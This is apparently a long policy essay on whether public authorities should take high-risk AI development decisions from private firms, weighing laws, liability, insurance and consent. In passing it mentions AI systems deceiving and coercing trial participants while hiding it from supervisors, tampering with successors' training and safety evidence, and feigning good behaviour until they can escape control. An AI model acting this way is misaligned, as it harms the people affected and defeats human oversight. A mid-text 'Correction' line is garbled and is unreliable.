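# When public authorities should take over high-risk AI development decisions from private firms

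## Who decides now, and what it means to move a decision

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable of its time. A few private companies build these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in the United States. The models write software, do research and answer questions on almost any subject, and some of these skills would also help a person break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. California and New York both define a "catastrophic risk" in statute as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model's escape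 from the control of its developer or user.

Companies still mostly decide for themselves whether to run such risks. People in AI policy now disagree about whether they should, and about when a public authority should decide instead. Much of the argument is about releasing models, but a developer makes at least four choices that can expose outsiders to harm.

The earliest decision is whether to start a large training run, the long computation that sets the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights has the model, so once training ends a thief could take it, even if no customer ever sees it. The next decision is whether to use the model internally, on the company's own code and research, which can happen before a release or without one. Deployment makes the model available to people outside the company, usually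 through a website or a programming interface. The weights stay on computers that the developer controls, so the developer can still change the safeguards or switch the model off.

Publishing the weights removes that option. Anyone can download the files, copy them, alter them and remove the safeguards, and no later order will bring the copies back. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary for the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, points out that the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. A rule that relies on developers to report incidents therefore works poorly for published weights.

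### Who has the final say inside a firm

Several leading developers have written down how they make these choices in company safety frameworks, documents that set out which dangerous capabilities a developer looks for, what safeguards it applies when it finds them, and who approves the next step. Developers began writing these frameworks voluntarily. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes them as a foundation for later laws in California, New York and the European Union.

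Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a detailed example. Anthropic's specialists assess the risks of its models and draft a Risk Report every three to six months. The report goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member responsible for carrying out the policy. These two "make the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any resulting plans for development or deployment. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body of outside trustees that elects some of the company's directors) only after deciding. However, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

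Outsiders can comment in this process but have no vote. Anthropic must bring in an external reviewer when a report covers models able to automate AI research and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewer publishes a commentary, but nothing in the policy lets the reviewer delay a model. The public may learn about the risks of internal use only after that use has begun, because Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model already in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has analysed publicly. It is odd to allow this delay for internal use, since the same policy warns that AI systems widely used inside AI companies could tamper with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety.

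Such a framework also lasts only as long as the company wants it to. According to GovAI, the first version, from 2023, committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy. It now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, says that it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations unilaterally, and promises delay mainly in situations that depend on what its competitors are doing. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In the policy, Anthropic itself suggests that third parties should eventually determine which developers have to argue for the safety of their systems and whether the arguments are good enough.

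At the end of November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported for CNN in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by the company's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), presented its recent steps as voluntary and unilateral, and as a model for legislation that does not yet exist. Even if the pause was wise, a private company chose it and can end it on its own.

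### What the law requires in December 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the first American law on frontier AI safety, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, notes that the governor had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, the year before SB 53 passed.

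California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceed a set amount of training compute. Such a company must write, publish and follow a safety framework. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it specifies, it must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. It may not retaliate against safety staff who warn the authorities of a catastrophic danger.

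None of this lets an official block a model. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports and reviews incidents. The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, where a violation means a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement or a breach of the company's own framework. Under the last of these, a company breaks the law if it deploys a model above the level of danger its framework allows. But the company chose that level and can change it, provided that it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

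The statute also treats the four decisions unevenly. Starting a large enough training run makes a company a "frontier developer", but the company does not have to report the run itself. A large developer must, however, explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. No separate rule covers publishing the weights. The definition of "deploy" includes making a model available to others for use, modification or copying, so a developer files the same report for publishing weights, which it cannot reverse, as for offering access that it can later withdraw.

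*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends the general design. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while public bodies gain the means to check their claims. Governments that act too early may entrench bad rules, and those that wait may leave people unprotected. The report treats better evidence as the solution. That seems to me a fair reason for legislators to begin with disclosure, and the report itself argues that SB 53 should not be the last word. This argument leaves open what a public body should do when the evidence looks alarming and the company wants to go ahead.

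[Correction to the paragraph above: "That seems to me-too-early legislators a fair reason" should read "That is a fair reason".]

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not bind anyone yet. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers can already register, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November. Most of the duties in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* match California's, but the deadline for incident reports is shorter, at 72 hours. Fines for repeat violations can reach $3 million.

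One section of the Act bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless they have a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The requirement does not work as a safety licence, because the statement contains nothing about whether a model is safe and the Act gives officials no power to reject a developer on safety grounds.

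The European Union goes further. Its AI Act places extra obligations on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", as Global Network Initiative's *"Hard" Governance in AI Development* summarises. They must evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that European developers disclose directly to regulators, whereas California's SB 53 requires publication. Article 93 of the AI Act also allows the European Commission to request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model, backed by the threat of fines. A European developer thus makes the initial decision to release a model, but a public body may later reverse it.

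### Degrees of transfer

A public body has taken over a decision when it, rather than the developer, has the final say on a given training run, internal use or deployment. Laws can move toward this gradually.

Disclosure obliges the firm to tell the public or a regulator what it is doing. A compulsory audit adds an independent evaluator, whose negative findings may embarrass the firm without stopping it. A waiting period requires the firm to give notice and wait a fixed time before acting. American merger law works in roughly this way. Companies notify the government of a large merger and wait, usually for 30 days, after which they may complete it unless the government obtains more time or goes to court. A power to stop leaves the activity lawful until a public body orders otherwise. Prior approval makes it unlawful for the firm to act without first getting permission. Global Network Initiative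 notes that China requires such approval before deployment, partly to enforce censorship. Under public operation, a public body trains or runs the model itself.

The names of these arrangements can mislead, but three questions help classify a real one. What happens if nobody acts? Who bears the burden of proof, and so loses when the evidence is unclear? What happens when a deadline passes without a decision?

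| Arrangement | If nobody acts | Burden of proof | When a deadline passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The firm goes ahead | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The firm may owe a fine for a late report |
| Compulsory audit | The firm goes ahead, though it may owe a fine | The firm must show compliance, but failure stops nothing | The same |
| Waiting period | The firm waits, then goes ahead | Any official who wants a longer halt needs grounds for it | Silence means yes |
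| Power to stop | The firm goes ahead | The public body must show danger | A temporary order lapses |
| Prior approval | The model stays where it is | The firm must show that the model is safe enough | Silence means no, unless the law provides otherwise |
| Public operation | Nothing happens | The public body must satisfy whoever oversees it | The public body sets its own timetable |

The final say moves from the firm to the authority somewhere between the waiting period and the power to stop, depending on the details. If a statute requires prior approval but treats 30 days of silence as consent, an understaffed agency will in practice impose only a waiting period. If a statute lets officials stop development on mere suspicion, developers will in practice ask for permission before they act.

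The type of decision also matters. An order to withdraw a model works while the weights are on the developer's own machines but achieves very little after they are published, so a public body that wants the final say on publishing weights must have it before publication. A legislature need not choose the same degree for all four decisions. It could require prior approval for publishing weights and only disclosure for internal use.

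### A voluntary review and a compulsory one

The American executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary review, in which the government invites developers to submit their models before release and anyone may decline. Formally, the firm keeps the decision. If nobody acts, the firm releases the model. It does not have to prove anything, and a missed deadline has no consequences for it.

The answers change if no firm dares to refuse. Governments award contracts, control exports and open investigations, and a developer may reasonably fear retaliation through any of these powers. Suppose every developer waits for a favourable signal from officials before releasing a model. If officials say nothing, the model stays inside the company. The developer has to persuade them, and a deadline doesn't help a firm that is afraid to rely on it. This is in effect prior approval, but without the safeguards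 a statute could attach, such as a published standard, a duty to give reasons and a route to court. A firm will struggle to appeal because there is no official refusal to challenge.

Universal compliance is weak evidence that a review is binding in practice, because firms may take part simply because it costs them little or is useful to them. Better evidence comes from a developer that declines the review or releases a model over an objection. If nothing happens to that developer, the review is voluntary, at least for it. A company that depends on federal contracts might still feel bound by the same review.

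OpenAI proposed roughly the reverse in June 2026. Its blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reproduces and annotates, says that no single company should decide the pace of AI innovation. Developers would have to submit the most capable models for evaluation before public release to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a body within the US Department of Commerce. CAISI would recommend safeguards but would have no power "to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide whether to deploy. If CAISI ran out of time, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could deploy without penalty.

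This plan requires an evaluation and a waiting period before a model's public release, but the firm keeps the final decision. If nobody acts before the deadline, the firm can release the model without proving that it is safe. Even if CAISI proves that the model is dangerous, it cannot block the release, though the finding would bring publicity and might strengthen a later lawsuit. For internal use, OpenAI proposed periodic assessments by private organisations that CAISI would certify.

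Khan accepts that disclosure and later liability could work for most of what the plan covers, but objects to relying on them in the worst cases, where a lawsuit cannot undo the harm. The deadline rule makes the problem worse, because the evaluation would bind developers least when CAISI was most overloaded. A draft House bill implied funding of about $100 million a year, and CAISI would have to compete with the companies for the few people who can do the work. Khan also grants that OpenAI's design prevents a single government censor from standing between a company and its users, which is a legitimate aim.

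Khan suggests fixing this by giving CAISI either more money or, when it misses a deadline, a time-limited extension. An extension would help with slow evaluations, but it would not transfer the decision, since a developer facing a damning report could still release the model once the extra time ran out. Unlimited extensions would transfer it, but badly, because CAISI could block a model indefinitely by never finishing its evaluation, without having to show that the model was dangerous. Anthropic's competing proposal, which appeared eight days after OpenAI's, would transfer the decision explicitly, by letting the government block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

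## The argument from harm that firms would not pay for

A government that can block a model can act before anyone is hurt. Victims in the United States can already sue afterwards, and a company that expects to pay for the damage it causes has a reason to be careful. But a court can take from a company only what the company has. That limit is the basis of a four-step argument for deciding in advance:

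1. A firm that is choosing whether to train, use or release a model weighs the costs that it will itself bear.
2. The worst harms from a frontier model would cost more than the firm could pay.
3. The threat of damages therefore leaves the firm too careless, because it ignores the part of the harm that it could never pay for.
4. So someone other than the firm must decide beforehand.

The middle two steps are standard economics. Lawyers call a defendant who cannot pay in full "judgment-proof". In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the economist Steven Shavell (1986) showed that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that causes $100,000 of harm exactly like one that causes $30,000. An electricity company with $100 million in assets may therefore build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, even though it ought not to build one, and may then spend too little on safety.

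### A tenth of the incentive

Suppose a firm worth $100 billion is about to release a model that has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm (probability times size) is $10 billion. The firm cannot lose more than $100 billion, so its expected liability is only $1 billion. It therefore has reason to spend only a tenth of what preventing the harm is worth.

*Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the general formula. Let x be the cost of the care a firm takes, p(x) the probability of an accident given that care, h the harm and y the firm's assets. The public is best off when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. The firm instead minimises x + p(x)min(y, h), where min(y, h) is the smaller of its assets and the harm.

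A safeguard that halved the risk in the example would prevent $5 billion of expected harm but save the firm only $500 million, so the firm would refuse to pay $2 billion for it. The same problem affects the decision to release. If the release earned the firm $3 billion and benefited nobody else, the firm would go ahead, although the expected harm is more than three times the gain.

The gap depends on how large the harm is relative to the firm's value. A firm worth $500 billion would take half of the trillion-dollar harm into account, and the original firm would take full account of any harm below $100 billion. The largest developers could pay for harm at the bottom of California's statutory definition of catastrophic risk. This argument therefore supports a transfer only for harms well above the statutory minimum, or for developers with far less money.

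A firm would also lose customers and reputation after a disaster, but this does not raise the limit on what its owners can lose. They can lose at most the whole value of the company, whether through lawsuits, a collapse in sales or both. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also finds that markets discipline firms to some extent when the victims are customers, but much less when they are strangers.

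The legal rule matters more. The example assumes strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took reasonable care pays nothing, which can strengthen its incentive to take care. Suppose the safeguard costs $800 million and a court would count it as reasonable care. Under strict liability, the firm would refuse to install it, because doing so would save only $500 million. Under negligence, the firm would install it to avoid the entire $1 billion of expected liability. Shavell proves that this effect can produce full care even from a firm that could not pay for all the harm. But the firm would still refuse a $2 billion safeguard, which would cost more than it saved.

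The first step of the argument is the easiest to doubt, because executives have consciences, fear prison and would not want to die in a pandemic that their own model helped to start. Anthropic's pause on releases in November 2026 suggests that a developer may give up income for safety, although caution can also be good business. But the argument does not depend on every firm being selfish. One developer that thinks mainly about its own losses is enough to cause the harm, and a law has to work for that developer too.

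### Four conditions for acting in advance

Even if damages do too little, a regulator would not necessarily do better. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) argues that the case for regulating in advance is stronger when the authority knows more about the risk than the injurer does, the injurer could not pay for the harm, victims would often fail to sue, and regulation is cheap enough to run compared with liability.

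Firms probably know more about their models than public authorities do, because they train the models, see the test results first and employ most of the specialists. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that agencies are badly placed to write and update safety rules for a technology that the companies understand better. (Tort law lets victims sue for wrongful harm.) Rules can also require only precautions that already exist, whereas a firm that must pay for all its accidents has a reason to look for new ones. But a firm's knowledge is useful to the public only if the firm has a reason to act on it. In the example, the firm might know exactly how dangerous its model is and still turn down the $2 billion safeguard.

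Firms' limited ability to pay is a reason to control AI development in advance rather than rely on lawsuits afterwards, at least for the largest harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. If so, ordinary damages work worst for the harms that make up most of the danger. Courts might also stop working after a severe enough disaster.

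Whether a developer could escape a lawsuit depends on how the harm comes about. Courts could often trace an accident to a particular model more easily than they could trace a flood to one factory's carbon emissions. But developers would escape liability for other harms. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives the example of a developer that publishes details of its methods. This helps weaker rivals catch up, which makes the leading companies hurry and take less care. No court would hold the original developer responsible for a resulting accident. A foreign developer may also have no assets that a domestic court can seize, and governments often have immunity from lawsuits.

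Cost is harder to judge. A court spends money only after someone has been hurt, but a regulator spends it every year on writing rules and carrying out inspections. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* therefore concludes that lawsuits are a good fit for very improbable events. It also concludes that regulation works better when companies are too poor to pay for the injuries they cause.

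A catastrophe caused by a frontier model would be improbable, but it would cost more than the firm responsible could pay. Cost alone therefore doesn't settle whether public authorities should take over development decisions. The regulator's job is easier because only a few companies build these models.

Some of the four points favour regulation and others favour liability. A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983), finds that regulators err because they lack knowledge and that liability fails because some injurers escape lawsuits or cannot pay. Using both generally works better than using either alone.

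"Regulation" in this literature usually means safety rules, which are weaker than a power to refuse permission. Shavell points out that a firm subject to safety rules only has to follow them and doesn't bear the harm that remains, so it may engage in the activity when it should not. A public body that could refuse a training run or a release could correct this if it judged the risk well enough. The case for transferring the decision to a public body is therefore strongest where the model should not be built or released at all, and weaker where a known precaution would make it safe.

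### Compulsory insurance

Several remedies would correct the firm's incentives while leaving the decision in private hands. The crudest is to require every developer to have enough assets to pay for the harm it might cause. In the example, that is $1 trillion, which would exclude nearly every developer, including firms that could easily afford the $10 billion of expected harm.

Insurance needs much less money up front. A fair premium for full cover would be $10 billion, and a safeguard that halved the risk would cut the premium by $5 billion, so the insured firm would be willing to pay $2 billion for the safeguard. The law would have to require this cover, because nine-tenths of the premium would pay for losses that the firm would otherwise never bear, and it would not buy the cover voluntarily. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, cites studies of environmental damage that found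 strong evidence of the judgment-proof problem, and evidence that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes.

This depends on what the insurer can observe. If it cannot tell a careful developer from a careless one, it must charge both the same, and a fully insured firm then has no financial reason to take care. Shavell shows that compulsory cover can then be worse than no cover, because an uninsured firm at least risks its own assets. An insurer can check whether a developer has installed a particular safeguard, but it would find it harder to check whether staff took a worrying test result seriously the day before a release.

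The insurer must also be able to pay. If insurers offered only $200 billion of cover, the firm would face about $3 billion of the $10 billion in expected harm, counting both the premium and its own assets. A similar gap exists for nuclear operators in the United States. The law caps their liability at the insurance available, as *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes, but an accident could cause more damage than that.

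Trout accepts that the market will not solve this by itself, and proposes a narrow insurance mandate for catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies usually exclude. The mandate would bar developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. Instead, a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers, would cover a few major developers. It could inspect its members, refuse cover and pay for safety research that no single developer would fund. American car insurers did something similar when they jointly funded a research institute that rates how well vehicles protect people in crashes.

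The plan deals with accidents rather than deliberate attacks, because an attacker will not buy insurance against the harm he intends. Trout writes that "insurers will never replace the police." Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), also describes compulsory insurance as no substitute for regulation.

Strictly speaking, compulsory insurance does not leave the decision with the developer, because a firm that can neither find an insurer nor raise enough capital to cover itself may not deploy. A firm without that capital therefore needs prior approval from a private insurer, which answers to its owners and has no duty to the people at risk beyond paying what its policy requires.

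### Damages for near misses

Weil would make firms pay punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, for the risk of catastrophes that did not happen. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive and pressure people into taking part, and hide this from its supervisors. If 100 participants each suffered $100,000 of harm, ordinary damages would be $10 million. If the court also found that deploying the system had carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $2 billion, so each participant would receive a further $20 million in punitive damages. The developer would pay before a catastrophe could leave it unable to, and other developers would learn how much they could owe for taking such a risk.

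This approach works only if near misses are common enough. A developer certain to have one would expect to pay the full $2 billion. If only one such deployment in ten led to a near miss and a successful lawsuit, the award would have to be $20 billion to have the same effect. At one in a hundred, it would have to be $200 billion, which the firm worth $100 billion could not pay. In the original example, with $10 billion of expected harm, roughly one deployment in ten would have to lead to a near miss and a successful lawsuit to keep the award within the firm's assets.

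Weil concedes that the scheme fails if warnings are unlikely, but sees no strong reason to think they are. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes how warnings might fail to appear if a system that understood its situation served its users faithfully until it had a chance to escape human control. Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without making a catastrophe any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil replied that courts should set punitive damages according to how closely the two dangers are linked, so that a firm gains most from precautions that reduce both. This is sensible in principle, but a jury would have to judge the strength of that link, which safety researchers cannot yet measure well.

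Courts would also have to change how they award punitive damages. They usually require malice or recklessness, and they dislike awards many times larger than the compensation. The award in the drug trial is 200 times larger. Weil answers that state courts or legislatures could change these rules, and that any policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of the danger. A jury would at least make that estimate after seeing how one system failed, whereas a regulator has to guess beforehand.

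That reply is strong against a regulator who writes detailed rules, but weaker where a mistake is irreversible. Even Weil suggests that some direct regulation of published model weights may be warranted, along with security rules and government help against hacking by foreign states. The scheme requires more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, so it does not rely on near misses alone.

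### Certification in exchange for protection

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Dean Ball (2025) proposes reducing liability instead. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety and security standards. Developers could choose to join one of these bodies, which would audit them every year. In return, nobody could sue a certified developer in tort over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. A developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, and would remain liable for its own accidents, such as a model that escaped during internal testing.

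The case for the exchange rests on a comparison with other basic technologies. Fraud victims cannot sue the telephone company, and nobody sues a power company because a criminal used electricity. Intelligence has even more uses, so a developer could be liable for almost anything its customers did. Ball adds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money, and that judges and juries without technical expertise would write the first safety standards. On the last point, Weil responds that juries already rely on expert witnesses in other technical cases.

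The comparison with electricity is weaker for a model that gives expert help with a weapon, because the developer can often see the request and refuse it. Ball expects private bodies to require such precautions, but there is a limit to how much they could demand. A developer will join only if meeting the standards costs less than the combined value of the lawsuits it avoids and the sales the certificate brings. If the trillion-dollar harm in the example came from misuse, protection from those lawsuits would be worth at most $1 billion to the firm. A certifier that asked for $5 billion of precautions would probably lose the firm as a customer, even though the precautions might be worth the money to the public.

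Ball gives legislators the option of weakening or removing the protection for incidents that cause more than, say, $500 million in damage. This would restore the threat of a lawsuit over the worst disasters, but the firm still could not pay for them. To stop developers from all choosing the most lenient certifier, the commission could revoke that certifier's licence, and all its customers would lose their protection at once. Ball calls this a blunt instrument. Because there are only a handful of developers, a single certifier might cover half the industry, and the commission might hesitate to revoke its licence.

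A certifier also could not stop a release. It could withdraw the developer's protection, but the developer could still release the model and risk losing in court.

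## The argument from risk imposed without consent

The argument about unpaid damages would not apply to a developer rich enough to pay for any harm its models could cause. Many people would still object if that developer's executives alone decided to take a small risk of causing a pandemic. Money could not compensate the people who died, and nobody would have asked them whether they accepted the risk.

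On this view, people have a claim not to face a risk of death that others have chosen for them. No developer can ask everyone on Earth for permission, so there has to be a substitute for individual consent. A government accountable to the people at risk can plausibly give permission on their behalf, whereas a company is accountable to its owners.

### Why compensation is not enough

Part of this argument comes from Robert Nozick, a philosopher who wanted the state to do very little. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked why people may not do whatever they like to each other as long as they pay for the damage. In his example, a man who hears that someone slipped, broke an arm and won $2,000 in court might think the victim lucky. But if a stranger warned the man that he might break his arm next month, and would pay him $2,000 if he did, the man would spend the month in fear. The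 stranger would compensate people whose arms he broke, but nobody would compensate those who worried and came to no harm.

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But fear is a weak basis for a ban, because people can fear something harmless or get used to something dangerous. Nozick himself says that the question of forbidding an act arises only if it threatens people's rights, not if it merely makes them unhappy.

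Nozick also gives reasons that do not depend on fear. A society that allows harm as long as the victim is compensated lets some people use others as means to their own ends, and money may not make up for some injuries, with death the hardest case. He considers paying everyone who bears the risk, instead of only those it harms, but calculating and making the payments would be enormously expensive, and the developer of a frontier model might owe one to every person alive.

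Nozick also thinks that residents who stop a nearby factory from using a very dangerous process owe its owner nothing for the lost profit. But they would owe compensation to a person with epilepsy whom they banned from driving, because driving is a normal part of most people's lives. Training a frontier model is much more like running the factory. By this reasoning, a government that blocked a dangerous release would probably owe the developer nothing.

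### The problem of driving

A right against risk seems to forbid far too much. Anyone who drives through a town slightly raises the chance that its residents will die. If driving required every resident's consent, any one of them could veto it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as a society of stalemates. Nozick could not find a principled way to set a level of risk below which the right would not apply. People who believe that stealing a penny violates someone's rights recognise no minimum for harms that are certain, so they have little basis for setting one for possible harms. According to *A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016), the problem seems fatal to such a right unless someone can justify a threshold.

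Trains can endanger a passer-by as much as a forced game of Russian roulette would, if the gun has enough chambers. People allow trains and forbid the game because trains are useful. Someone has to judge which activities are useful enough, and Nozick notes that without a state, no central body is capable of making these decisions or "entitled to make" them. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's wider case for the state fails at every step. Even so, the problem Nozick describes remains.

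Adding up costs and benefits does not solve the problem either. Sven Ove Hansson (*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, 2004) imagines a gas leak in a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only qualified repairman, who has a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas and give each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance of dying. Sending the repairman leads to 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas leads to 10. Hansson argues that a rational person could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to put nearly all the danger on one man.

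### Hansson's answer

Hansson starts from a presumption that nobody may expose another person to risk, and then looks for exceptions. If each act had to bring the exposed person more benefit than risk, traffic would stop, since a stranger's journey usually does nothing for her. But she gains from a practice in which everyone may drive, including her. People also exchange different kinds of risk. Someone may live near a factory whose products she never buys, while using goods from a distant factory that endangers someone else.

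Such exchanges can still be unfair. Hansson imagines a society in which a protected upper class gets most of the benefit from dangerous work, while the workers are only slightly better off than they would be outside society. He therefore concludes that exposing a person to risk is acceptable only within "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". Whoever imposes the risk must justify it to her individually, not just by its benefit to society as a whole.

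Hansson calls this a preliminary proposal, and it leaves a lot open, including how to measure a fair share. Nozick had already raised the difficulty, for a similar idea, that a child who dies in a road accident never gets to enjoy the freedom to drive. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, looks for the solution in the nature of risk instead of the nature of rights.

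The driving example fits frontier AI development poorly. Most adults can drive, and drivers face much the same danger they impose, whereas only a few companies can build a frontier model. Their executives would also be in danger in a pandemic, but stand to gain far more than most of the people they expose. Drivers also have to obey speed limits and licensing rules that public authorities set. The example therefore supports letting people impose risks within public limits, but not letting them choose those limits themselves.

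Developers could reply that they offer a different kind of exchange, in which everyone bears some danger and everyone benefits from cheaper software and faster medical research. Hansson's rule allows this. But a developer largely chooses its own prices and customers, so the company imposing the risk also decides who benefits. Many people doubt that they will. In Quinnipiac's poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and 34% expected more good than harm. The doubters may be wrong, but a developer's own forecast of the benefits is a poor reason to overrule them.

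Frontier AI development could become fair if public rules limited the danger and spread the benefits. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts nuclear systems, where risk management followed the values of democratic institutions, with AI, where technologists set the tolerable level of risk themselves. This account of AI fits California, where a developer chooses the tolerable level of risk in its own safety framework, but it is too simple for the European Union, where the Commission can ask for a model's withdrawal.

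### Risk as domination

In 2018, residents of Chandler, Arizona, slashed the tyres of self-driving cars that Google was testing on their streets. One of the cars had nearly hit a ten-year-old boy. His mother complained that nobody had asked "if we wanted to be part of their beta test". The car did not injure him, so it isn't obvious what wrong the company had done to the family.

Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022), in *Dominating Risk Impositions*, answer that the company dominated the residents. They draw on republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy in which a person is unfree if someone else has arbitrary power over her, even if that power goes unused. Power is arbitrary when its holder can use it at will and with impunity. An enslaved person whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because the master could change his mind. A careful developer may therefore dominate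 the public even if it voluntarily pauses its releases, as Anthropic did.

Maheshwari and Nyholm add to Hansson's rule the condition that the practice must not involve domination. Without this condition, even a fair and beneficial practice could leave people with no say and no way to object. They suggest giving the people at risk a part in the decision, or at least the means to contest it.

Driving is a difficulty here too, because every pedestrian depends on drivers' choices. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that driving may involve a little domination, which its benefits usually outweigh. This is not very satisfying, since any developer will say the same about its model. Their own definition of domination supports a better reply. Drivers must follow rules they did not write and face penalties for breaking them, so they act neither entirely at will nor with impunity. A developer that could pay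 for all the harm it caused would not act with impunity either. The charge of domination would then rest on its power to act at will, and would be weaker than the charge against a company that could escape liability through bankruptcy.

### A small risk with large shared benefits

Suppose a release has a one in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, spread evenly across the world, and the model's medical discoveries are expected to save 10,000 lives, spread just as evenly. The expected death toll is 100, so each person's added risk of death is one in 80 million. Each person's expected benefit is 100 times larger. Hansson's rule probably permits this release if the discoveries reach everyone.

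Under this argument, a developer still could not declare its own release acceptable, because it profits from the release. But a legislature could authorise a class of releases in advance, just as it lets people drive without approving each journey. Developers would then decide on particular models within publicly set limits. Consent therefore requires such limits, but does not by itself require an official to approve every model.

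The limits would have to apply to total deaths as well as each person's risk. Hansson reports that the risks of death most commonly proposed as too small to worry about are one in 100,000 and one in a million. A 1% chance of killing a million people gives each person on Earth a risk of one in 800,000, which is within the looser limit even though the expected number of deaths is 10,000.

### A risk to people abroad

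Suppose an American regulator approves a model whose most likely catastrophe is an epidemic that would mostly kill people in countries with few hospitals. A resident of Lagos has no more say over the regulator than over the developer. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites democratic theories under which decisions affecting the public should include the people affected. The paper refers to citizens, but there is no obvious reason to apply the principle only within a country's borders.

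The US government's approval can thus authorise a risk to Americans, but if the risk falls on everyone, it can authorise at most the part that Americans bear. Foreigners might even be worse off if the government decides instead of the developer. A government might accept danger abroad in return for a military or economic advantage at home, while a developer with foreign customers has at least some commercial reason to protect them.

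*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that states have an international obligation to regulate AI, partly because human rights law can require precautions before the evidence of a danger is conclusive. This could give the resident of Lagos a claim to protection, but still not a vote. A regulator could partly respect that claim by counting foreign deaths equally and consulting other governments. Joint approval by several states would come closer to consent, but it would be slow, and each state might gain a veto like the one that would stop all driving.

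Hadfield and Freedman's *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* suggests that governments could make access to their markets depend on a check by a private verifier licensed in any of a group of trusted countries. This would help countries that cannot test models themselves, but it would not protect them from a pathogen made with a model sold elsewhere.

### A government that accepts a risk most citizens reject

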